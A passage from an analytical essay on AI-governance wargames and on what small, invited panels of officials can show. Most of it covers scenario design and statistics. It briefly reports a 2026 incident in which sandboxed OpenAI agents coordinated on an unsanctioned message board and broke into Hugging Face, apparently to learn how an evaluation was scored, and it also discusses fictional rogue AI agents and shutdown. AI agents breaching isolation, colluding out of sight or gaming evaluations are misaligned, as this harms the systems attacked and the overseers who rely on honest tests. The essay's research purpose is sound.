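Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe games for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France about FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals use for cyberattacks. In the scenario, the government had publicly supported FlowGPT's developer. Officials in all three countries reached similar conclusions. They had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased account. They also saw that acting against the company would mean admitting their own mistake.

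Each of these scenarios gave the players a technical claim they could not check, so the design certainly encouraged the belief. But a senior official knows whether the ministry has a team that could check it, and if it had one, somebody would probably ask for its help. Although there were only three European games, they are therefore better evidence on this point than games in which analysts play officials.

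Another recurring belief concerns attribution, or establishing who is responsible for an attack. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to know this before almost anything else. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China's help, and if a rogue AI agent was spreading through the world's networks, they needed that help quickly. They thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

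RAND's designers created the uncertainty about who was responsible by hiding the culprit, but the players themselves linked each possible culprit to a response. They assumed that a government has to settle the question of blame before it can act decisively, although they found some measures that would make sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They also wanted to know whether an AI agent had attacked by accident or on somebody's orders. Uncertainty about further attacks made them more willing to take aggressive and disruptive steps.

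Cyber Surprise also withheld the culprit's identity from its players, who had no reliable information about the Chinese system or the progress of comparable American models. In Societal Warfare, protests, foreign propaganda, computer intrusions and physical attacks overlapped, and players struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond. RAND wrote all three scenarios around a crisis whose source was hard to identify, so their similar findings don't independently confirm one another.

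Shutdown is the subject closest to the invented halting game. Robot Insurgency's first move presents a government that is already considering whether to shut down digital systems, so the players did not have to come up with the idea. In all four runs, they questioned whether the United States could shut down vehicles, robots and infrastructure on a large scale, and asked how it could turn off only the most dangerous ones. They noted that this would need the cooperation of the companies that make and use the machines, some of them abroad. Some players added that a shutdown switch would have to be physically built in, since attackers who control a machine's software might disable any other kind.

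Comparing the runs also reveals an assumption that most players seem not to have noticed. In the second move, all four groups recommended responses that depended on large-scale coordination with companies and allies, but only one group pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks needed for this. The other three may have discussed the problem without the notetaker recording it, but more likely they assumed that communications would work. A questionnaire would have included a question about this only if its author had already thought of it.

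RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* reports that players in nearly every game expected AGI to displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment schemes could respond. Players also warned that income tax revenue would shrink just as demand for public spending rose, and that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist governments. The expectation that support schemes would fail is more interesting than the prediction of economic disruption, which was the subject of the games. An economist could test parts of that expectation against the schemes' actual capacity.

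Players' claims about people outside the game deserve less weight. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players found hostile propaganda succeeds because its targets already distrust governments and AI companies, not because it is convincing. This may be true, but the scenario had China exploiting existing grievances about jobs and AI safety, and the former officials, law students and academics who played then explained why it worked. They could not observe whether anyone would believe the propaganda. The finding shows how these players think public distrust works, and a survey experiment could test whether they are right.

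### What divided the players

The deepest division in Two Moonshots was over whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting lead. Predd and colleagues found that players who expected such a lead wanted a more aggressive response and were ready to bypass the government's usual procedures. They would consider options that helped American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Other players gave more weight to the danger AI poses to humanity, and were prepared to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

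These positions are easier to understand as results of different beliefs than of different temperaments. Someone who thinks a rival's lead would be permanent believes there is only one chance to prevent it, so even a dangerous step may look worthwhile. If the United States could catch up in a year by copying, buying or stealing the technology, losing the race would be much less serious. The players might have agreed on what to do if they had first agreed on how long a lead would last. An organiser could ask each player before the discussion how many months they expect a lead to last.

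The expected length of the lead also affected the argument about how much time was left to act, which depended partly on how players defined AGI. A player could believe that AGI was a year away and still see no emergency if they expected the winner's lead to be short.

In Cyber Surprise, many players leaned towards escalation because they feared falling behind for good. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* reports that players in RAND's six sessions considered sabotaging the Chinese system, LING MAO, or exploiting American access to Chinese networks before that access disappeared. Some suggested stealing the model. Several thought in terms of "use it or lose it", even though they knew that China might retaliate and were not sure who had launched the attacks.

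The scenario strongly encouraged this reaction. It opens with the discovery that American access is vanishing, so any delay means a loss. The players added the assumption that this loss would shift the balance of power for a long time. Nobody played the Chinese leadership, so nobody could retaliate. In a game with a Chinese team, such as Tsunami, the same people might have sabotaged less after seeing how that team responded.

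In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that belief in a lasting lead is dangerous because it drives countries into an all-out race. They propose making the American AI ecosystem resilient enough to reduce the risk of conflict, by analogy with measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their argument is not a result of the games, but a future game could usefully test it. A control team could tell half of its groups that American AI would survive a Chinese breakthrough, then compare how many groups in each half chose sabotage.

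A game about biological weapons produced a different disagreement. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players' advice depended on whether AI had made existing biological threats somewhat worse or had changed them completely. Players also debated whether a government should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The answer to the first question affects the second. Watching groups that already have laboratories and training makes sense if AI gives them only modest help, but if it lets many more people build a weapon, there are too many to watch, and restricting the models becomes more attractive.

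The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which helps whichever side is right, so their support for it doesn't imply agreement about AI. The fictional pandemic they had just played through probably influenced the choice too.

The European officials disagreed about when a wave of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, and the debate took up time they could have used to respond. In the second move, an open-weight competitor to FlowGPT appeared, with equal capabilities and few safeguards. The officials lost most of their influence over the danger, since they could no longer deal with it by pressuring one developer. They also discussed whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. Adding the second model is a good example of game design that exposes an assumption, because any plan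 that relied on a cooperative developer stopped working.

In two runs of Robot Insurgency, players disagreed about what civilians should do about machines that might turn dangerous. Some favoured something like civil defence, in which civilians might themselves destroy the machines. Others objected that this could wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Neither group settled the matter, though both agreed that the government would need a clear message. A report that mentioned only this agreement would have left out the disagreement about what the message should say.

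### Comparing the games with the events of 2026

The games had touched on several things that happened in 2026, so rough comparisons are now possible. A match between a game and an event matters more if the players predicted the event than if the designers wrote it into the scenario.

No Intelligence Rising team held back its most advanced AI, but a real company now appears to have done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

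The comparison is loose in several ways. Anthropic stopped releasing new models to the general public but kept using them itself, though it planned to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. It attributed the pause in releases to misuse by other people, while a team in the game might fear that the system itself would cause a disaster. Pretraining is also not deployment, and the delay is more like the pauses that some Intelligence Rising players made before AGI than a last-minute refusal to deploy.

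OpenAI came closer to acting on an immediate safety concern. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A company can therefore stop work on its best systems when something goes wrong, even when it has strong competitors. But this pause, too, affected development rather than a product ready for use, and it lasted only eleven days.

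Games with long turns could easily miss such pauses. In the free-form games that preceded Intelligence Rising, each turn represented one or two years. Eleven days is 3% of a year, and six weeks is about 12%. Players choosing their actions a year at a time are unlikely to include pauses that short, and a team that waits for a full turn gives up far more than Anthropic did. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Companies may be willing to pause briefly because they lose so little of their lead.

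The events of 2026 therefore count against a broad reading of the finding, in which AI developers never slow down for safety. They don't test the narrower claim that a developer will deploy a decisive system despite an imminent danger if a rival is close behind. The designers could make future comparisons easier by using one-month turns near the end of the game and recording separately when a team pauses training, internal use and public release.

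In both Robot Insurgency and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents attacked computer systems without instructions to do so, and investigators had to work out why. Hindsight cannot explain the resemblance, because RAND had published its account of the games nine months before the break-in. The evaluator METR investigated the break-in independently and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

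RAND's fictional agents killed people and took over factories, while the real ones were trying to get around a test. Any credit for anticipating autonomous attacks belongs mostly to RAND's designers, who wrote the premise. In the first move, players considered a rogue AI agent as only one of several possible culprits, and the control team then told them the answer. The series has at least nine scenarios, so it is not very surprising that one resembled a later event.

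Some of the players' beliefs held up reasonably well. They wanted experts who could quickly examine an AI agent and explain its motives, and such experts were needed after the break-in. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. In RAND's scenario the AI never communicated, so the players worried about how to understand it. The real agents had been exchanging messages, which investigators could read.

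The players' interest in shutdown also looks sensible, though the problem that arose was narrower. OpenAI says a central system can now stop its models' output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. This works on jobs that OpenAI runs itself. Players in Robot Insurgency were asking how a government could stop vehicles, robots and infrastructure belonging to many companies, and OpenAI's system would not do this.

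The courts had little place in the game's design, and the players paid them little attention. Robot Insurgency put everyone in a meeting of the president's security advisers, where the natural questions were about China, military responses and emergency powers. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A game with a state attorney general, an AI company and the company its agents had attacked might have brought out beliefs about liability that a meeting of security advisers would not.

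These events fit the European officials' worry about relying on developers better than they fit any prediction about rogue agents. OpenAI itself gave the explanation for its pause in September, and it was Amodei who said that no incident was behind Anthropic's delay. METR's investigation shows that outsiders can sometimes check for themselves, but not that a government could have done so during the attack, which the officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had found they could not do.

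## What a small, senior, non-random panel can show

Before play began in the halting game, 13 of the 24 players named the regulator as the body with the authority to halt the AI agents. The organiser can report that count but cannot conclude from it that 54% of senior officials think so. Four problems, often grouped together as "small sample", prevent that conclusion, and more runs would solve only some of them.

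| Problem | What can go wrong | Would more runs help? |
|---|---|---|
| Few runs | A fairly common behaviour never occurs | Yes |
| Players who influence one another | Twelve people who have talked each other into a view look like twelve pieces of evidence | Yes, with new players each time |
| Selection by network | A belief that is common in one professional circle looks like a belief common among experts | No, unless the organiser recruits from other circles |
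| Seniority | Senior people may think differently from the people the finding is about | No, only a comparison with other players would help |

### What a few runs can miss

If a player group refuses an order to halt the system in one run out of five, there is a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that four independent runs will include no refusal. RAND published its account of Robot Insurgency after four runs, so its analysts could easily have missed a behaviour that common. With ten runs, the chance of missing it would be 11%, and it takes 14 to bring that below 5%.

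A few runs can also make a behaviour look universal. Players in all four Robot Insurgency runs questioned whether the United States could shut down machines on a large scale, but a concern that arises in 47% of runs would appear in all four about 5% of the time. Only one of the four groups pointed out that the attackers had probably compromised the communications its plan relied on. If the runs are treated as independent, a standard 95% interval for the share of groups that would point this out goes from about 1% to 81%. The runs show that groups can overlook the problem, but provide almost no information about how often they do.

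Smith and colleagues put off any analysis of trends until they have enough runs of a single scenario. They changed the scenario slightly between their four runs, so the runs were not exact repeats.

Intelligence Rising has a much longer record, with no team in 43 games holding back its most advanced AI over an imminent danger. If the games were independent random draws from some larger set of games, and teams held back in a share *p* of that set, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − *p*)⁴³. Setting this equal to 5% gives

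*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/43) = 0.067,

so the 95% upper bound would be about 7%. It would be tempting to conclude that teams hold back in fewer than one game in fourteen.

The games do not meet the condition because they were neither randomly drawn nor independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the players came by word of mouth and were "relatively socially clustered". All the conference games took place at effective altruism events, where concern about risks from AI is widespread. The facilitators also exchanged lessons, so one game could influence how they ran the next. In the extreme case where the facilitator's style determined whether any team held back, three facilitators would provide three observations rather than 43, and the upper bound would be 63%.

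The number 43 is doubtful for other reasons too. Written forms exist for only 17 games, and zero cases in 17 would put the bound at 16%. A game also counts only if some team had an advanced system and an urgent reason to hold it back. If that happened in 20 of the games, the bound would be 14%. These figures show how much the bound depends on which games are counted, but none is a real estimate, because they all still assume random, independent games.

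### Counting players who influence one another

The ten Viral Uplift games had 119 players, but they provide less information than 119 independent survey respondents would, because people who have spent two hours in the same discussion tend to give similar answers.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect. Let *m* be the average number of players in a game and *ρ* the within-game correlation, which measures how much more alike two players from the same game are than two players from different games. At 0 they are no more alike, and at 1 everybody in a game gives the same answer. The design effect is

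*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

and the effective sample is the number of players divided by *D*. With 119 players in ten games, *m* is 11.9. If *ρ* is 0.3, *D* is 1 + 10.9 × 0.3, or 4.27, and the 119 players are worth about 28 independent ones. If *ρ* is only 0.1, they are worth about 57.

Both values of *ρ* are assumptions. RAND could estimate the real value by asking players for private answers before and after each game. The answers would probably be correlated even before the game, because colleagues often attend the same session.

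The formula has a practical consequence for anyone with money for twice as many players. The table assumes a correlation of 0.3.

| Design | Players | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 games of 12 | 120 | 28 |
| 10 games of 24 | 240 | 30 |
| 20 games of 12 | 240 | 56 |

Doubling the number of players in each game adds almost no information. If answers from players in the same game have a correlation of 0.3, ten games would give no more information than about 33 independent players (10/0.3), even with a thousand people in each game. Running more games with new players would add more.

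When a group decides jointly, the simplest approach is to count decisions rather than people. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied how weaknesses in the computer networks that control nuclear weapons affect a crisis. In their game, 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an imaginary state. The researchers assigned whole teams to different versions of the game, so the sample size for comparing cabinet decisions is 115. In RAND's usual format, the whole room advises one president, so Viral Uplift produced ten sets of recommendations and Robot Insurgency four.

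In the halting game, 24 players in four groups of six would provide about as much information as ten independent people at the same correlation. Even that estimate is too high, because the same control team gave all four groups the same rulings.

### How an invitation list can produce a finding

An effective sample of 28 would be useful if those 28 people resembled the experts the report is about, which depends on how the organiser found them.

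For Robot Insurgency, the RAND team first invited current and former officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then people from agencies that AGI might affect. It also invited people recommended by earlier invitees or by RAND's AI policy experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This is a sensible way to find people who can discuss a rogue AI agent for two hours without preparation. But an official who thinks AGI is a distraction is less likely to have worked on it, to be recommended by a colleague or to accept the invitation.

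A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. If a share *f* of all relevant officials holds a belief, and those who hold it are *k* times as likely as the others to end up in the game, their expected share of the players is

*f* × *k* / (*f* × *k* + 1 − *f*).

Suppose that one official in five believes the first country to build AGI would keep its lead permanently, and that these officials are six times as likely as the others to take part. They would then make up 1.2/(1.2 + 0.8), or 60%, of the players before anyone read the scenario.

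The belief can then end up in the findings without anybody making a mistake. Players in one run after another say that losing the race would be irreversible. The notetakers record it, and the analysts, who are looking for recurring points, report that players consistently held this view. That is true of the players, but a reader who takes them to represent national security experts in general will mistake a result of who was invited for a discovery made through the games.

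The findings would depend on which network the participants came from. People who met through AI safety research probably share the view that a race between companies is dangerous, while people from national security agencies may find it natural to treat China as the main opponent. The notes may also omit assumptions that everyone in the room shares.

More runs don't make a panel more representative if the same kinds of people are invited. RAND has run hundreds of AGI simulations, more than enough to find behaviours that four runs would miss. But if they all drew on one network, the extra runs would measure that network's opinions more precisely. One run with people from outside it, such as insurance executives, trade union officials and engineers who doubt that AGI is close, could be more informative than ten more with the usual participants. If the belief in a permanent lead disappeared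 in that run, the organiser would have good reason to suspect that it came from the choice of participants. If the outsiders held it too, the finding would be stronger, though one run wouldn't be conclusive.

Organisers can at least make the problem visible by asking players who recommended them and how many of the others they already knew. *Items for Immediate Disclosure*, the July 2026 reporting rules of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), requires researchers to describe how they contacted, selected and recruited participants. The rules cover focus groups and interviews as well as surveys, and wargame organisers could easily follow them in their reports.

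### Why the panel has no margin of error

An analyst could put the 13 out of 24 into the usual formula for a margin of error,

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*),

and get 54% plus or minus 20 percentage points. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula describes how much results vary when chance alone decides who takes part. In the halting game, the organiser decided, along with the invitees' diaries and their willingness to come.

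OPRE (2024), a research office in the US Department of Health and Human Services, describes the probability that a given person joins a non-random sample as "unknown (and unknowable)". There is also no complete list of the population the sample came from. At AAPOR's 2026 conference, the pollster Gary Langer quoted the association's view that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading".

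AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) allows researchers to report a measure of precision for a non-probability sample only if they define it, describe the model behind it in detail, and explain how they validated the model's assumptions and calculated the measure. Otherwise they must state that they used a non-probability sample, that they give no measure of precision, and how this may affect the conclusions. Large online surveys sometimes try to meet the condition by giving more weight to under-represented groups, a method that OPRE says requires strong assumptions. The organiser of the halting game has only 24 participants and no reliable figures on the beliefs of those who stayed away, and so cannot check a model.

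Without a model linking the panel to other officials, the share who would name the regulator is almost completely uncertain. Suppose 2,000 officials might one day face a decision like this. In the game, 13 of them named the regulator and 11 did not, and the other 1,976 could answer either way. The true share therefore lies between 13 and 1,989 out of 2,000, or roughly 1% to 99%.

Sampling error is also only part of the error, even in a well-run poll. Dominitz and Manski (2024) want pollsters to report a total margin of error that includes every other source of error as well. They base it on the mean squared error, which combines the two parts like this:

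total error = √(sampling error² + bias²).

In the example of the permanent lead, 20% of officials hold the belief but 60% of the players probably do, a bias of 40 points. With 24 independent players, the standard sampling error is 10 points, so the total error is about 41 points. With 240 players from the same network, the result would look far more precise because the sampling error would fall to about 3 points, but the total error would still be about 40.

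### Whether senior people decide differently

Readers often give extra weight to a wargame because its players were important. The best evidence on whether important people respond differently from other people comes from experiments rather than wargames.

A 2022 meta-analysis by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer combined studies that had run the same experiment on two groups: political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers, and ordinary citizens or easily recruited volunteers. The experiments changed one detail of a question and measured how much this changed people's answers. Of the 162 treatment effects Kertzer compared, 39 (24%) differed significantly between the elites and the public. Chance alone would produce about eight such differences even if the groups were identical, and after a correction for this, 19 (12%) remained significant.

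If that result carried over to wargames, organisers could often replace an undersecretary with someone much easier to recruit. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) re-examined the evidence in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. The result survived many of their checks, including the removal of 23 effects that were placebos or otherwise unsuitable, but when they also pooled similar treatments from the same study, the share of significant differences rose to 23% after correction. The larger problem was that most of the treatments had little effect on either group. Only 28 significantly affected the public, and only 30 significantly affected the elites.

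Two groups that both ignore a treatment will look alike, whatever their real differences. The groups differed in 43% of the cases where the treatment had a significant effect on the public, and in 63% of those where it had a significant effect on the elites. These higher figures are probably somewhat exaggerated, because selecting cases with significant effects favours estimates that were large by chance. Guntermann and Lenz also consider the number of cases too small for strong conclusions. Still, the 12% figure looks more like a result of weak experiments than a reliable measure of how similar the groups are.

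Kertzer also compared attitudes, using 1,504 matched foreign policy questions asked between 1975 and 2018. After he adjusted for demographics, the correlation between elite and public opinion ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, depending on the year. Guntermann and Lenz found a similar correlation, 0.87, among untreated participants on questions not limited to foreign policy. Much of what looks like the effect of holding office may therefore come from the kind of people who hold it. A high correlation does not mean that the groups agree, though, because it would be perfect even if officials were always 20 points more willing than the public to use force.

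Other experiments find that holding office does not make people more principled. Curtis Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public. All three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance.

None of this research asked who can switch off a government's AI agents. An official may have seen a regulator telephone the prime minister's office first, whereas a member of the public has no view on whether one would. Seniority probably matters most for this kind of inside knowledge and least for general attitudes to risk or conflict. Reddie (2024) still lists how elite and non-elite play compare as an open question for wargaming.

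Inside knowledge doesn't make people good forecasters either. Green's experts barely beat novices at predicting decisions in conflicts, although Todd's AI experts underestimated AI progress less than superforecasters did. Two studies of such different tasks prove little, but they fit the idea that expertise helps more with predicting a technology than with predicting how people will respond to it. In games about governing AI, players mostly have to predict what people will do.

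### When senior players are the right people to ask

An organiser can reply that none of this matters, because the game was not meant to represent the public or experts in general. If the question is how senior officials would decide, senior officials are the relevant population.

The reply is persuasive only if the players are the people in question. Only seven of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were current or former principals, meaning people who had held posts at the top of government, and one of the four runs had none. The reply doesn't apply to a finding that combines their views with those of junior analysts. The games that Shamir and colleagues ran for senior European officials come closer to meeting this condition. But those officials were playing cabinet members, so their decisions partly reflect how they expect their ministers to act.

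The players must also make up a good part of the population. Suppose only ten named people would take part in a real decision to halt the government's AI agents, and six of them play. If five of the six privately write that the regulator's order is enough, then at least five and at most nine of the ten believe it. This conclusion requires honest answers but not random selection. The same reasoning left a range of 1% to 99% for 2,000 officials, but it gives a useful range for ten. An organiser who wants to rely on seniority should therefore list the people who would really decide, a group that will change with the next election, and report how many of them played.

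Even a panel that included every decision-maker might behave differently in a real crisis. Tecott accepts that a game may resemble real decisions more closely than a survey does, but doubts that the resemblance is close enough to show how policymakers would act. When millions of lives are at stake, it is a leap to conclude that players would think and behave as they did in the game. A halt to disability payments is far less extreme, but players still lose nothing if they get it wrong.

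A panel's seniority supports some uses of a game much better than others. If the former deputy head of the regulator says that the office never gives orders to ministries without political approval, that is good evidence of how the regulator works. An order the same person gives in the game's second move is weaker evidence of what the next head would do. The engineer on the panel is a better source on whether the AI agents would stop.

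### Which claims a panel can support

The same record can support one claim well and another not at all. The table ranks five claims from the halting game, starting with the one that depends least on the panel.

| Claim | Example | Support from a small, invited panel |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption exists | Some officials rely on an off switch | Strong, if the record is good |
| How it works in a decision | The regulator group did not contact a minister because it thought its own order was binding | Fairly strong for that group |
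| The range of views | Players named the regulator, the company and the prime minister's office | Partial, because other views may exist |
| How common it is | Most senior officials think the regulator can order a halt | None beyond the people in the room |
| Whether it is true | The regulator can order a halt | None, unless a player supplies something that others can check |

One well-documented case is enough to show that someone holds an assumption. If the head of benefits wrote a plan that depended on an off switch, then at least one person in a responsible position assumed there would be one, however the organiser chose the players. This is often the most useful finding for a sponsor, because one person with such an assumption in the wrong post can ruin an emergency plan.

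To support a claim about how an assumption affected a decision, an analyst needs every kind of evidence in the assumption register. Even then, the analyst has shown only that the belief can lead to that decision. Another group might hold the same belief and decide differently for some other reason, such as courtesy to a minister.

The panel gives a minimum for the range of views. A view that 5% of officials hold would be absent from a random sample of 24 people 29% of the time. If the players answer only after hours of discussion, and their 24 answers carry as much information as about ten independent ones, that figure rises to roughly 60%. An invited panel can be even more likely to miss the view, since the organiser's network may contain nobody who holds it. Researchers can report that players named at least three bodies, but not that officials fall into three camps.

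Reports often describe how common a belief is with words such as "many" and "consistently". Smith and colleagues write that many participants thought current capabilities would be insufficient against the attack in their scenario. "Many" could mean three people in each run or 40 of the 50. A count such as "31 of 50 players, in all four runs" would be better because readers can see that it refers to the players. If nobody kept count, the report should say so.

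Agreement within the panel does not make a belief true. All 24 players could be wrong about the regulator's powers, especially if they learned about them from the same official summary. Sometimes a player settles a question, for instance by citing the section of a statute that excludes ministries. In that case the statute is the evidence, and it would be just as good if the other 23 players disagreed.

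### Two findings rewritten

The first example is the result from Intelligence Rising. People could easily repeat it as "AI developers will not hold back their best systems for the sake of safety." Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported what teams did in a game, and this version turns their observation into a claim about real companies. A defensible version would be:

Three facilitators who helped design the game report that in 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. Players came largely by word of mouth, and written forms exist for 17 of the games. The rules created a race, and teams may have deployed because they feared a rival, thought waiting would not help, or wanted to win.

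The second example needs less correction. Shenk and colleagues write that participants in Viral Uplift identified better biological surveillance and early warning as "the highest-priority capability need". Strictly, this is a statement about the participants. But with 119 of them, some of them senior officials, a busy reader may take it as an expert ranking of what the United States should pay for. A safer version would be:

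In ten games about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, RAND's analysts found that players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. The 119 players were officials, analysts and subject specialists whom RAND had invited, and they had just faced an invented pandemic. It would take a separate study of costs and benefits to determine whether surveillance is the best use of public money.

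If the notetakers recorded the ranking in each game, the report should add how many of the ten groups put surveillance first. The analysts could also look for the assumption behind the request. Players who ask for earlier warning presumably expect the present systems to warn too late, which the people who run those systems could check.

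## Repeated games, randomised games and AI players

Extra runs are much more informative when the organiser deliberately changes something between them. In an experimental wargame, the designer writes versions of a scenario that differ in one respect, assigns player groups to them at random and compares the decisions. This works well for testing an assumption that came up in an open game. But it takes many groups, and human players are expensive, so some designers have started using language models instead.

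### How an experimental wargame works

Suppose the organiser of the halting game wants to know whether the prime minister's office relies on the regulator's technical knowledge. An experimental version could have 40 groups of six, each playing that office. Half of the groups, chosen at random, read that the regulator's inspectors examined the AI agents last month, and the other half read that no inspector has ever seen them. The rest of the scenario is identical, including the messages from the regulator, the company and the departments, which the control team writes beforehand. The organiser records whether each group orders a halt.

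If 15 of 20 groups order a halt when inspectors have seen the agents, and 6 of the other 20 do when inspectors haven't, the gap could still be due to chance, because the groups differ in other ways. One may include a cautious former minister and another a confident engineer. To test this, the analyst can randomly split the 40 decisions into two sets of 20, thousands of times. About 1% of the splits produce a gap of nine or more, so the sentence about inspectors is the more likely explanation.

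For group *i*, let *Y*ᵢ(1) be its decision if it reads that inspectors have seen the agents, and *Y*ᵢ(0) its decision if it reads that they haven't, with 1 for a halt and 0 for none. The effect of the sentence is the average of

*Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0)

over the 40 groups. Nobody can observe both decisions for the same group, but random assignment allows each half to stand in for what the other half would have done. The estimate is 0.75 − 0.30, or 45 percentage points.

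That is an estimate of cause and effect among the groups that played. Randomisation doesn't make those groups representative of others. Suppose the sentence raises the rate of halting by 60 points in groups that trust the regulator and has no effect on the rest. The average effect would be 45 points if three-quarters of the invited groups trust the regulator, but only 15 points among comparable groups elsewhere if a quarter of them do. Running the experiment again with groups from the same network would only confirm the 45-point estimate.

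Control also limits what a game can elicit. Scripted messages can't be adapted to a clever move, and decisions are easiest to count when players choose from a list. If the list has no option to telephone the company's engineers, a group that would have done so can't show it.

### A rival with unknown AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, tried this approach in early 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played the leaders of Green State, a fictional nuclear power with a treaty to defend small Orange State against Purple State, another nuclear power.

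The organisers assigned players at random to two groups, which met in separate rooms. One group received an intelligence briefing on how far Purple State had built AI into its armed forces and government. The other group knew that Purple State had such systems but not how it used them. The players did not know that the organisers had scripted all of Purple State's moves, which escalated from a territorial crisis to a limited missile attack and then to mass strikes on Green State's early-warning radars and bomber bases.

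In the first round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24, graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were. In the later rounds, players chose military responses and the part of Purple State's command network to attack, and rated the risk of nuclear escalation. The two groups did not differ significantly in their mix of diplomatic, economic and military tools, the average severity of their first responses, their targets or their estimates of nuclear risk. In their military response to the mass strikes, however, players who knew about Purple State's AI preferred limited strikes, while the other group chose a more forceful non-nuclear attack.

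CSIS takes the lack of differences as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But with 14 or 15 players a side, only a very large effect was likely to show up. Players in the same room had also discussed the crisis together, so their responses were not independent. The one significant result could be due to chance or to a single persuasive player in the less informed room. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and if AI made no difference to any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

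The discussions are more useful as evidence of assumptions. Players in both groups assumed that people still ran Purple State and that diplomats could reach them. They wanted more surveillance in the region even though Purple State's algorithms might misread it as preparation for war. Some of the less informed players worried that cutting Purple State's communications would make a bad algorithm worse by depriving it of new information. The better-informed group was wary of hitting data centres, which often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications. The list of 24 responses could not have captured any of this. CSIS suggests adding versions of the game, such as one in which the rival has no AI. A version in which Purple State's leaders really had handed control to a machine would test the assumption that people were still in charge, which the players seem to have relied on most.

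### An AI weapon in the Taiwan Strait

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis set in 2026, in which many small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

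In the first move, each team recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Teams read that the weapon had high or low accuracy and that its crew had high or low training, both assigned at random. In the second move, whatever a team had advised, the president had used the weapon and a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese militia. Each team was then randomly assigned a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

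China's attitude affected the experts' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. Accuracy may have mattered little to these teams, perhaps because the order to protect American lives outweighed it, although many people would expect advice about an AI weapon to depend on it. With about 24 teams on each side, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Only the teams' discussions could show whether they considered accuracy and set it aside or hardly noticed it.

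Because the president ignored the advice, every team began the second move in the same position, so their responses can be compared directly. It also means that no team faced the consequences of its own recommendation. In Perla's definition of a wargame, events depend on the players' decisions, and by that standard both experiments are only partly wargames.

### Conversation or control

In *Wargaming as a Methodology*, Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) argue for experimental wargaming and complain that the "guild-like communities" around wargames have often resisted advances in social science. Lamparth and colleagues credit Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, in *Next-generation wargames*, with using large datasets to overcome small samples. Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory write in War on the Rocks that an analytic game should quantify statistical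 significance, account for errors and biases, and include enough control runs.

Brightman and Dewey reject the comparison with experiments. They object that games lack controls and that participants continually influence one another, so an analyst cannot isolate one factor. They also distrust numbers derived from opinions. In 2011 an outside sponsor asked the Naval War College to plan the introduction of a tool that the US command responsible for nuclear forces hoped would predict how nuclear deterrence strategies might fare. The tool required modellers to assign a value to the strength of each causal link. Brightman and Dewey feared that its precise output would give commanders a false sense of security, since the values reflected the modellers' own biases.

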